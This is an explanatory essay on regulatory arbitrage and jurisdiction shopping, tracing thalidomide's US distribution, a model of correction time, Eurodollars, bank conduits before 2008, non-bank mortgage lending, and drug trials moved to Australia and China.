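# Regulatory arbitrage and jurisdiction shopping as ways around slow approvals

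## What approval delays are for, and three ways around them

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it while its economic substance stays much the same. People use it to pay less tax, escape a costly standard or avoid waiting for approval. Many laws forbid an activity until a public body has permitted it. For instance, a company may not sell a new medicine until officials have examined its application, which can take months or years. The wait gives officials time to do their work, and during it someone, often in another country, may also discover that the product is dangerous. A company may be able to avoid the wait by starting elsewhere, changing the legal form of a deal or fitting its product into an exempt class, but the public may then lose the protection that the delay provides.

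### Thalidomide in the United States

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency on 1 August. Kelsey recalls in her autobiographical reflections, published by the FDA, that her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill and thought the application suitable for a newcomer.

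The law at the time favoured the applicant, because a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object within sixty days. Kelsey understood that this had once happened by oversight. To prevent automatic approval, the reviewers had to tell the company what was missing, and the company could then resubmit. All three reviewers of thalidomide found something missing. The chemist, who read German, caught mistakes in the translated documents. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug very poorly, so their tolerance of large doses might be little evidence of its safety. Kelsey found that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies.

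Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, describing painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell about it, and then asked what months of exposure to the drug might do to a fetus. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy. The company kept pressing for approval, since sedatives sold best at Christmas and it had already missed one season. On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug in Germany. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Germany, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had each connected it with severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its American application on 8 March 1962.

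Kelsey writes that the news of this harm surprised her and that the agency had objected on theoretical grounds, because nobody had shown that the drug was safe. Her refusals kept it off sale for almost fifteen months, while doctors in countries that had allowed it discovered its effects from injuries to children there. According to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, the drug injured some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* (1962) reported at least 56 cases in Canada, where Merrell had a licence.

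Thalidomide still reached Americans. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, until 1962 a company could freely send an unapproved drug to qualified investigators if it was labeled investigational. Merrell used this exemption to run a sales campaign. Its instructions to salesmen, which the FDA later obtained, presented the drug as all but approved, and some doctors were told they didn't need to bother much with records. When Kelsey asked who had received the tablets, the company named thirty or forty investigators, but the actual number, Time reported the following summer, was 1,231 doctors. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the supply at more than 2.5 million tablets and the number of patients at about 20,000, at least 207 of them pregnant.

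Tantibanchachai and Kelsey both count seventeen affected births in the United States. Tantibanchachai attributes all of them to patients in the trial, while Kelsey, whose agency questioned the doctors one by one, connects about ten with the trial tablets and seven or more with tablets from abroad. Kelsey's account is better, though she doubts that even this count is complete, because nobody could tell how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused. The foreign tablets reached Americans outside the trial. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts that Sherri Chessen, a television presenter in Arizona, took pills her husband had carried home from England and learned what they were only in July 1962.

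The exemption also slowed the response once the warning had come. According to Scientific American, Merrell wrote in December 1961 to the 37 doctors named in its application. The other doctors heard from the company in February or March 1962. Until April, the FDA believed that Merrell had the matter under control. That month the cardiologist Helen Taussig returned from six weeks in Germany and showed Kelsey photographs and case histories. The agency then demanded the full list of recipients. On 20 July, nearly eight months after the German withdrawal, Merrell reported that it had completed a recall.

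Confusion about where people were taking the drug had already misled scientists too. A German researcher, H. Weicker, suspected a common cause and asked American medical centres whether they had seen the same deformities. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, and reasoned that a drug sold in both countries could not explain an epidemic in only one. A country that holds a product back can serve as a comparison group for countries that use it, but only if people know which countries are using it.

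Congress had argued over drug reform for five or six years. On 15 July 1962 *The Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page, and less than three months later the *Drug Amendments of 1962* became law. They ended automatic approval. The government now had 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing, and the company could not sell the drug until it was approved. The company also had to supply substantial evidence that the drug worked. For investigational supplies, the amendments allowed the government to demand animal tests before human ones, proper records, and a signed promise from each investigator not to pass the drug on. Investigators had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless they judged this infeasible or against the patient's interests. Regulations followed in 1963. They narrowed the exemption but did not quite eliminate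 it. Kelsey recalls that a few years later dimethyl sulfoxide again went out to large numbers of investigators, and the agency again learned their names afterwards.

### Approval, liability and arbitrage

An approval regime forbids an activity until a public body permits it. The alternative is after-the-fact liability, under which the activity may start at once and whoever causes harm pays or faces punishment later. Liability avoids the wait, and it may be enough where money can repair the damage. It is a poor substitute for approval where the damage is permanent and the victims are many, as with thalidomide.

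Regulatory arbitrage against an approval regime takes three forms. In jurisdiction shopping, a company chooses a favorable place or regulator, such as by testing a device in a country that requires less evidence. Restructuring changes the legal form of a transaction. A firm that needs permission to buy a rival's factory might instead lease it for 99 years and run it as if it owned it. In category choice, someone fits an activity into a class that the rule exempts or does not mention. Merrell did this with its tablets, promoting a product it meant to sell while treating it legally as research material. One scheme can combine several of these forms.

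None of this is lawbreaking in itself. A company that sells an unapproved drug and hopes nobody will notice is evading the law, and so is a doctor who invents trial results. Kelsey mentions one such doctor, whom the Justice Department prosecuted at about the time she was reviewing thalidomide. Avoision lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Merrell's campaign fits that description better than either of the others. The law let companies supply drugs for investigation, and Merrell sent supplies while telling some recipients not to bother with the records that would have made them investigators. A government needs inspectors and prosecutors to stop evasion, but they are of little use against avoidance until somebody changes the rule or persuades a court to read it differently.

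That takes time, and two periods matter. Catch-up time runs from the first significant use of a way around a rule until the law covers or accepts it. For the investigational tablets, it was roughly two years, from Merrell's application to the October 1962 amendments. Correction time is the time available to notice a harm and act on it before the activity becomes widespread or the harm irreversible. Approval regimes provide correction time, whether or not their designers intended it, and a way around the approval can take it away.

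### When correction comes in time

A simple condition illustrates how these quantities fit together. Count in months from the day on which somebody is ready to begin the activity. Let D be the time until a warning appears and R the further time that regulators, doctors or companies need to respond to it. Let A be the delay through the approval regime and B the delay by the quickest way around it. Correction comes before wide use if

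D + R ≤ min(A, B)

where min(A, B) is the smaller of the two delays. Suppose that approval takes 24 months, that a warning appears after 9 and that the response takes 6, and that no way around exists. The response is complete at month 15, with 9 months to spare. Now suppose that a company finds a way around that takes 4 months. Nothing about the danger, the warning or the response has changed, but wide use begins at month 4 and correction comes 11 months late.

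The numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, once B is smaller than A, a longer approval adds no time for correction. Raising A from 24 months to 48 still leaves correction 11 months late, and it gives more companies a reason to look for a way around approval. The regulator can then improve the outcome only by lengthening B, which means closing the way around, or by shortening D and R.

Thalidomide fits the condition fairly well. D was almost 15 months, measured from Merrell's application to the German withdrawal, and Kelsey's repeated objections kept A longer than that. If the sixty days had run out unnoticed, A would have been 2 months. The drug would then have been on sale in the United States for about 13 months before the warning, and for some time after it, because withdrawing an approval was, as Kelsey puts it, a tedious procedure. For the investigational tablets, B was roughly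 zero, so correction came nearly 23 months late, the sum of D and R.

The case also shows that D depends on how early people elsewhere start using the drug, because a warning requires users. West Germany had sold thalidomide for about four years before Lenz raised the alarm, and D was as short as 15 months for the United States only because the Germans had started about three years earlier. If every country had imposed the same wait, the warning would have come later for all of them, unless a trial had supplied it. So people who bypass an approval sometimes produce the evidence that protects those who wait for it, but only if somebody is keeping track. Merrell's 20,000 American patients could have served as an early test, and FDA records show that one of the company's investigators had delivered deformed babies, but this led to no alarm in the United States.

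The condition treats late correction as failure even when the harm can be undone. A bank can refund an overcharge years later, while a child whose limbs did not form has no such remedy. The condition also treats wide use as something that happens all at once, but a workaround with limited reach can leave most of the protection in place. The investigational tablets failed the test by a wide margin, but they reached 20,000 patients rather than a national market, which is why the American count is seventeen and the German count is in the thousands.

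The harm done by waiting is missing too. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single-drug products a year before the 1962 amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Opponents of the law blamed it for holding back drug development and raising prices. Some of the missing drugs presumably did not work, and Congress meant to stop those, so the fall does not by itself measure a loss to patients. But some may have been good. Thalidomide itself turned out to help people with a painful complication of leprosy, and in 1998 the FDA let Celgene market it for them, on condition that doctors and patients register and that women take regular pregnancy tests.

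Finally, the condition holds D and R fixed while B shrinks, but artificial intelligence could shorten all three. In Lenz's initial questionnaire, about a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide, and the share rose to half when he asked about the drug by name. Software that searched prescription and birth records might find such a pattern much sooner. If AI halved D and R in the worked example, to 4.5 and 3 months, correction would still come 3.5 months late if B were 4 months, but it would come in time if B were 8. Whether correction comes in time then depends on which of these delays AI shortens most, and that may differ from one field to the next.

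### Bottlenecks and the ways around them

Whether such delays will slow AI itself is disputed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, building products and getting people and organisations to adopt them each have their own speed limit. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. In a later essay, also for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they list regulation among the limits, along with the work of building products and reorganising workplaces. The limits are strictest in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a hostile reply, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use the point to play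 down AI's impact.

Their present position gives more weight to how far AI may go. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they reject preserving present arrangements as a goal in itself. Their example is the clinical trial. AI may find new drugs faster, and trials will still take years. They think analysis should start from that observation and then ask whether testing could become faster, perhaps through computer simulation. In the terms of the condition, they would like to shorten A. That is safe if the faster test also shortens D by finding early what years of use would have revealed.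 Thalidomide is a reason for care, since the animal studies in Merrell's application made the drug look good.

The opposing view is that if companies can get around a bottleneck, it slows only those that stay. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues more generally that when a law ties obligations to risk categories, companies respond by reducing their formal exposure. They move functions across company or national borders, or split a system into parts and rebrand it to stay under a threshold. The regulator sees compliance, while the harm occurs where nobody is measuring it. Paz presents this as ordinary behaviour under competition, which seems right, but he offers no data on how often companies do these things or how much of the activity escapes regulation. He wants governments to expect such responses and simulate a rule's effects before imposing it, not to give up on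 rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They also call it brittle to rely on keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation, because that depends on a single chokepoint. They estimate that models anyone can download or rent trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. This is the same reasoning as in the worked example, with B at a few months. They prefer to rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would build it through measures that still help after a restriction has failed, such as better security for hospitals and power grids and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

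The disagreement is therefore limited to lawful businesses in regulated fields, and it depends on what causes the delay. Arbitrage can remove the wait for a permit in a day, but a hospital that adopts an AI system has to retrain its staff and rebuild its routines under any regulator and in any legal category. If most of the slowness is organisational, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, then going around the law gains a company little, and AI will spread gradually even where companies can avoid approvals. If the permit is most of the wait, their argument is weaker. A hospital must also treat patients where they live, under the authority that licenses it. A company whose product is software has fewer ties to one jurisdiction, and an AI-enabled actor (a person, company or automated agent that uses AI to find, set up or operate a way around a rule) may have almost none.

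## Banks: dollars deposited in London and loans moved off the balance sheet

Money is even less tied to a place than software is. A bank deposit is an entry in a ledger, and a bank can keep that ledger in another country or under another company's name. Banks have done both to escape limits on the interest they could pay and on how much they could lend without putting their shareholders' money at risk.

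These rules set standing limits and did not require approvals. A bank could take a particular deposit or make a particular loan without permission, but it had to respect the limit for as long as the business lasted. Getting around the limit saved the bank money but no waiting time, so the banking cases show how an activity escapes a rule rather than how it avoids a slow approval. Catch-up time still means the same as it does for thalidomide, because lawmakers had to notice the escape and respond to it.

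### Dollar deposits in London

In 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed, Congress banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap interest on savings and time deposits, which it did through Regulation Q. Banks also had to hold part of their deposits as reserves, which earned no interest. These rules covered deposits at offices in the United States. *Eurodollars* (Goodfriend, 1998) defines a Eurodollar as a dollar deposit outside American banking regulation, usually at a bank abroad. The name has nothing to do with the euro.

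Schenk's *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* traces the market to mid-1955 and to the Midland Bank, one of Britain's large deposit banks. Interest rates were high, and British banks had agreed not to bid freely for deposits in pounds. Changes in the foreign exchange market allowed Midland to borrow dollars instead, turn them into pounds and fix in advance the price of buying the dollars back. The first bank to use Eurodollars on any scale was thus getting round a British restraint, while the American ceiling on interest rates made dollar owners readier to lend to it. Schenk finds that London then kept most of the business mainly because of its regulatory environment. Wriston, who ran Citibank while the market was growing, recalls in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (2007) that the Bank of England left Eurodollars alone even when it imposed controls on the pound. His account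 agrees with Schenk's, although he disliked interest ceilings and his bank profited from the market.

Suppose that an American bank pays 5% on a deposit of $100 and must keep $10 of it in reserve. It can lend only $90, so each dollar it lends costs it 5/90, or about 5.6%. Its London branch, which needs no reserve, can pay the depositor 5.3% and lend the whole $100. The depositor earns 0.3 percentage points more, and the bank pays almost 0.3 points less on each dollar it lends. Now suppose that market rates rise to 7% while the ceiling on American deposit rates stays at 5%. The American office cannot match the market, so large depositors leave. The London branch can pay them 7% and lend the money back to its head office in New York. The bank's debt to the depositor is now legally located in London, but the dollars hardly move, because a London bank holds its dollars in an account with a bank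 in the United States.

The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, estimated the market at about $9 billion in 1964. In the summer of 1969, when American market rates were well above the ceiling, *Eurodollars a Working Survey* put American banks' borrowing from their European branches at $14.6 billion and estimated that this was well over 40% of the total. That implies a market of at most about $36 billion. By the early 1980s the usual estimates were several hundred billion dollars.

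The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond attributes this growth largely to the wish to reduce regulatory costs, though American rules do not explain all of it. Carlson and Wheelock, in *Near-Money Premiums, Monetary Policy, and the Integration of Money Markets*, also describe banks and investors looking for ways around the funding rules in the 1960s and 1970s. But they find that the volume and price of Eurodollars also depended on the supply of other safe short-term assets where investors could keep cash, especially Treasury bills.

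The United States first tried to extend its rules. In October 1969 the Federal Reserve imposed a 10% reserve requirement on what banks borrowed from their foreign branches, but only above an exempt base amount. The exemption gave banks a reason to keep borrowing. When the Federal Reserve suspended the ceiling on large short-term certificates of deposit in 1970, domestic money became cheaper than Eurodollars, but Manufacturers Hanover, a New York bank, was unwilling to give up its Eurodollars. It doubted the suspension would last and was ready to pay more for a while to keep funds exempt from reserve requirements.

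The United States then began to remove the limits. The Federal Reserve removed the ceiling on all large certificates of deposit in 1973, and in 1980 Congress ordered the remaining ceilings on savings and time deposits to end by 1986. In December 1981 the Federal Reserve allowed banks to set up international banking facilities, which are separate sets of accounts at an American office for taking deposits from foreigners and lending to them without reserve requirements or interest ceilings. Americans could not use them. The exemption let New York banks do their offshore business in New York, which brought back some of the activity that the rules had driven abroad.

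According to Murray (2025), in *White shoes in gray areas*, the term "regulatory arbitrage" came into common use in writing on financial regulation in the 1980s. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces it to discussions of offshore finance during the deregulation of that era, and follows its spread to many other industries, especially after the financial crisis of 2007–08. He objects to writers who apply it to every kind of legal avoidance in every period, because he thinks this hides the circumstances that made the term useful and encourages the belief that all regulation is futile.

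The Eurodollar supports Murray's objection to fatalism. London attracted dollars because American officials kept interest-rate ceilings below market rates and British officials chose not to interfere, and either government could have decided otherwise. Murray distrusts wider uses of the term, such as applying it to Merrell's thalidomide tablets, but such uses need not lead to fatalism. He also argues that economics and technology have moved a calculating attitude to rules from the edge of business to its centre, and that this weakens society's ability to manage risks together. The banks' next large workaround illustrates this concern well.

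### Loans in a conduit

By the late 1980s banks gained less from moving business abroad. Most of the ceilings had gone, and in 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed on minimum capital requirements for a bank's worldwide business. A loan made in London now required as much capital as one made in New York, but a loan held by a separate company might require none, so banks began moving loans off their balance sheets. *Post-Sovereign Money Creation* (Song 2026) treats offshore dollars and off-balance-sheet lending as parts of one history, in which financiers lower their own legal and regulatory costs and shift costs onto others.

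Capital here means the funding that a bank gets from its shareholders and does not have to repay. If borrowers default, the shareholders lose first, and depositors are in danger only when the capital has run out. The Basel agreement required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted for risk, and ordinary company loans counted at full weight. A bank with $100 million of such loans therefore needed $8 million of capital.

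To avoid this, the bank could set up an asset-backed commercial paper conduit, a company that exists only to hold loans and similar assets. The conduit typically bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off. It raised the money by selling commercial paper, short-term debt usually due in thirty days or less, to money market funds. As each batch fell due, the conduit sold new paper to repay it. The funds wanted a safe investment, so the bank that sponsored the conduit guaranteed the paper.

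The capital requirement depended on the wording of the guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to repay investors whatever happened to the loans, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank held the loans. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank promised to repay investors only if the loans were not in default. Regulators treated this as protection against a temporary shortage of cash, and before 2004 they required no capital if the guarantee ran for a year or less.

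The distinction meant little in practice. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain that banks defined default by slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The median commercial paper outstanding had 28 days to run, so if the loans deteriorated, investors could stop buying new paper and collect their money before the loans officially defaulted, which left the bank with the loss.

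The required capital is

8% × amount guaranteed × conversion factor × risk weight

where the conversion factor is the share of the guarantee that regulators treat as a loan. The American rule that took effect on 30 September 2004 raised this factor from 0% to 10% for short-term liquidity guarantees. For $100 million of company loans at full risk weight, the requirements were:

| Arrangement | Capital before the 2004 rule | Capital after it |
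|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps the loans | $8 million | $8 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 million | $8 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than a year | $4 million | $4 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less | $0 | $0.8 million |

Most conduits also had a credit guarantee covering 5 to 10% of their assets. If the guarantee covered 10%, the bank needed $0.8 million of capital before the rule and $1.52 million after it, made up of $0.8 million for the credit guarantee and $0.72 million for the liquidity guarantee on the other $90 million. The new total was still less than a fifth of the ordinary requirement.

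### The rule of 2004

The new rule made conduits more expensive, but they grew much faster after it than in the three years before, because banks had feared a much higher requirement. The energy company Enron collapsed at the end of 2001 after concealing debts in separate companies built much like conduits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting standards, then reviewed such companies and in January 2003 told sponsors to include many of them in their own accounts. If bank regulators had followed the board's decision, the requirement in the example would have risen from nothing to $8 million.

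On 20 July 2004 the Federal Reserve Board (2004) announced that banks could permanently leave conduit assets out when calculating their risk-based capital, even if the assets appeared in their accounts. The regulators had proposed a conversion factor of 20% for short-term liquidity guarantees, or $1.6 million in the example. American Banker's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules* reported that the industry was pushing for 7%. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and three other agencies jointly issued the full rule as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004). Seven commenters called 20% too high because past losses had been low, and one warned that American banks would fall behind foreign ones. The agencies generally agreed and settled on 10%.

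The agencies allowed the low factor although they understood the danger. The OCC text explains that a conduit might use the guarantee to sell assets to the bank at the first sign of trouble, exposing the bank to bad loans. To limit this, the agencies withheld the low factor from guarantees that could pay for assets 90 days or more overdue. But investors in 30-day paper could withdraw sooner than that, and low losses in normal years were weak evidence about a year in which all investors wanted their money back.

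A second American limit, the leverage ratio, compared capital with total assets without weighting them for risk, and the agencies refused to exempt conduits from it. Acharya and colleagues report that a bank could avoid this limit by selling an outsider a note that absorbed the conduit's expected loss, which took the conduit out of the bank's accounts. Because defaults had been rare, these notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets, or $100,000 in the example. The bank kept the risk of an unexpected loss, the risk that capital is meant to cover. Citibank used this method and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its own balance sheet.

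### Who bore the losses

Acharya and colleagues combined Moody's reports on all 938 conduits that the agency covered between 2001 and 2009 with banks' accounts and records of individual sales of commercial paper. Conduit paper outstanding in the United States grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it was the country's largest money market instrument, ahead of Treasury bills. Commercial banks sponsored 74% of conduit paper worldwide at the start of 2007. Citigroup's conduits had issued $92.7 billion, slightly more than the bank's core capital, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had issued more than twice its capital.

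Several comparisons suggest that capital rules drove this. Banks with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. Equity made no measurable difference to paper with credit guarantees, which protected investors about as well but did not reduce the capital banks had to hold. After the 2004 rule, commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper rose from $500 billion to $900 billion, while paper from mortgage companies and other sponsors outside the bank capital rules did not rise similarly. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. These comparisons are observational, and rising American house prices may also have encouraged lending after 2004, but a greater willingness to lend would not explain why banks preferred the guarantee that reduced their capital requirements.

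The profits also suggest that most conduits made sense only as a way around the rule. Acharya and colleagues estimate that avoiding the 8% requirement saved a bank about 0.4% of conduit assets a year, while the conduits earned about 0.1%. In the example, the bank made $100,000 a year and would have lost $300,000 had it needed full capital. The earnings estimate rests on figures from only two banks, so this conclusion assumes that those banks were not very unusual.

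On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the rate banks charged each other. Many funds stopped buying the paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. As investors had expected, nobody holding paper with a credit or liquidity guarantee lost money through default. Only 2.5% of all conduit paper had defaulted by the end of 2008, all of it under weaker guarantees.

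The banks took the losses. Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank with $1.3 billion of capital, had guaranteed conduits that owed $12.5 billion, and it needed a bailout eight days after the run began. Assuming that conduit assets lost 5 to 15% of their value, Acharya and colleagues put the loss at $68 billion to $204 billion for all sponsors together and at no more than about $5 billion for investors. Commercial banks alone would have lost at least tens of billions. These totals are based on an assumed loss rate and known amounts, because banks did not publish their actual losses. The division of losses between banks and investors is much more certain, and it contradicts the usual justification for lower capital, that the bank has passed the risk to somebody else.

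Full capital would not have covered a 15% loss either. Requiring it would probably have mainly discouraged banks from setting up the conduits, as it did in Spain and Portugal.

The accountants changed their standards again on 12 June 2009, bringing many more such companies into banks' accounts, for most banks from 1 January 2010. This time the regulators followed, with a rule published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2010). It ended the exclusion for conduits, effective on 29 March 2010. Banks had asked for at least three years to adjust, and some commenters warned that business would move to less strictly regulated countries. The regulators allowed a delay of two quarters and partial relief for two more. They also gave supervisors power to treat a separate company as part of the bank when the bank bore its risks,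 whatever the accounts showed, so that banks could not avoid the capital rules just by designing another note.

Almost six years passed between Enron's collapse and the run on the conduits. In the terms used for thalidomide, the warning came early and left plenty of time to respond, but the time didn't help because regulators confirmed the exemption in 2004 instead of acting on the warning.

### Mortgages from lenders that are not banks

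Tighter rules for banks also made non-bank status more attractive. Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, observes that after governments agreed on new bank rules in response to the 2008 crisis, financiers began to book transactions through institutions the rules did not cover. This is category choice, and researchers have made a rare attempt to measure how much of it regulation caused in the American mortgage market.

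In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) studied lenders that make mortgages but take no deposits, and so fall outside most bank regulation. These lenders' share of new American mortgages rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Their share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves borrowers with weaker credit, reached 75%. About a quarter of the non-banks' lending in 2015 came from firms that handled applications mainly online.

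Regulation and technology changed at the same time, so the researchers had to separate their effects. They looked at four changes that burdened some banks more than others: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past lending, and the closure of a lenient supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose banks passed to the OCC. The burden varied by county because different banks operated in each. Banks lent less in counties where the burden rose more, and non-banks filled part of the gap. To isolate the effect of technology, the researchers compared online lenders with other non-banks, which faced similar rules. The online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more and still gained customers, apparently because people would pay for convenience.

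The researchers then built a model in which banks, online lenders and other non-banks compete for borrowers and differ in regulatory burden, convenience and cost. They used changes in interest rates and market shares to estimate that regulation accounted for about 60% of the non-banks' growth between 2008 and 2015, and technology for about 30%. The exact split is uncertain because an earlier draft by Buchak and colleagues gave 55% and 35%, and because the researchers inferred the regulatory burden from market outcomes instead of measuring it directly. The evidence that regulation mattered more than technology is stronger, because the county comparisons also support it and don't depend on the model.

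Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) find in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* that non-banks replace banks in loans that are easy to sell, but not in loans that the lender must keep and fund itself. Most of the loans that non-banks sold carried guarantees from the Federal Housing Administration or from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Much of the risk from lending that left the regulated banks therefore ended up with public or publicly supported institutions.

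### How long the law took

Eurodollars let banks avoid the cost of holding reserves and keep depositors whom they could not legally pay a market rate in the United States. Savers and borrowers benefited unequally, because a household with a thousand dollars could not use London as a company with a million could. The Federal Reserve lost some of its control over bank lending. The United States took 14 years from Midland's first dollar deposits in 1955 to impose a reserve requirement on banks' borrowing from their foreign branches, and 26 years to allow offshore banking at home. The ceilings on savings and time deposits lasted until 1986, 31 years after the market began, and the ban on interest on business checking accounts lasted until 2011.

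The start of the conduit workaround is harder to date. American regulators introduced the risk-based capital rules in 1989, and conduits were already a market of several hundred billion dollars by 2001, so regulators took somewhere between 9 and 21 years to catch up. The capital requirement survived, but regulators made it stricter only after the banks had taken the losses and some governments had rescued them.

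Regulation had not caught up with non-bank mortgages by 2015, the last year in Buchak and colleagues' data. Borrowers whom banks had turned away could still get loans. The capital rules still applied to every bank, but half of new mortgages came from lenders they did not cover.

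## Drug trials and treatments moved abroad

Drug sales are harder to move abroad than bank deposits. A company that wants to sell a drug to Americans must do so under American law, but it can test the drug in other countries.

A company needs permission to test a new drug in people and separate permission to sell it. Phase 1 trials test safety and dose, often in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials check for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies to sell the drug. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) puts the average time from the first human test to that application at nine years. The paper reports on a meeting funded by the biotechnology industry's trade association.

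Permission to sell is a market-access rule, which applies where a product is sold or used, wherever the company made or tested it. An Australian approval does not let a company sell in Ohio. Permission to test depends on where the participants are, but the results can be used elsewhere, so measurements taken in Melbourne can go into an application to the FDA. A company can therefore choose another country for its trials and still reach American customers. If it chooses another country for permission to sell, it must give up those customers or persuade them to travel.

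### The thirty-day wait in the United States

Before testing a drug in people, a company usually tests it in animals, works out how to make it consistently and writes a plan for the trial. Many companies also ask the FDA for a meeting, which can take up to 60 days to arrange. The company then submits an investigational new drug application, or IND. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running. As when Kelsey reviewed thalidomide, no response from the FDA counts as permission, but here only to test the drug. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the trial.

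The 30 days are a small part of the wait. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, published *Operation Trialblazer*, a plan to keep early trials in the United States. It puts the average time between asking for the meeting and submitting the IND at 380 days. Once the 30 days are over, ethics review, hospital contracts and other steps can take up to 13 more months before the first patient enrols.

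HHS attributes some of this delay to companies doing more than the law requires. Some submit over six months of data on whether the drug stays stable in storage, although the FDA recommends only enough to cover the trial. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a small company would rather send too much than too little because a clinical hold can scare off investors. The FDA believes companies could save 6 to 12 months by leaving out unnecessary work. Much of the delay thus comes from preparing for a possible refusal, which a company doesn't have to do if it avoids the approval.

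### Faster routes in Australia and China

Under Australia's notification scheme, a company gives its trial plan and the evidence from earlier tests to a human research ethics committee, which reviews the science and the ethics. The hospital or clinic must authorise the trial, and the company notifies the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). The TGA's *Clinical trial notification (CTN) scheme* states that the agency does not evaluate any data about the trial at this point. The TGA acknowledges the notification within 5 to 10 business days.

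Australia also has an approval route in which the TGA evaluates the data, but it is compulsory only for the highest-risk class of cell and tissue products, with some exceptions. For other trials, the company chooses between approval and notification in consultation with the ethics committee. The TGA has evaluated fewer than ten applications under the approval route since the route began.

Lower costs also attract companies to Australia. The Reagan-Udall Foundation estimates that a Phase 1 trial costs 28% less there than in the United States. The Australian government also refunds 43.5% of eligible research spending, even to companies that owe no tax. A trial costing $2.5 million in the United States would cost $1.8 million in Australia. If all of that spending qualified, the company would get back $783,000 and pay about $1 million.

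China has two routes. A company that wants to sell its drug must eventually apply to the national medicines regulator, which had 60 working days to object to a trial and since 2025 has had 30 for eligible innovative drugs. Alternatively, a hospital can run an investigator-initiated trial after approval by its own ethics committee and a simple filing with the health authorities. Researchers use this route mostly for cell and gene therapies. The medicines regulator does not review the trial in advance, but the company can use the results in a later application to it. Reagan-Udall Foundation and HHS give these figures for the different routes:

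| Route | Reviewers before the first dose | Time | Cost compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA and ethics committee | 30 days from submission, then up to 13 months | – |
| Australia, notification | Ethics committee | 6 to 12 weeks from notification | 28% lower, before the refund |
| China, company trial | Medicines regulator and ethics committee | 30 or 60 working days for review | 50 to 60% lower |
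| China, investigator-initiated | Hospital ethics committee | About 6 months from idea to first patient | 50 to 60% lower |

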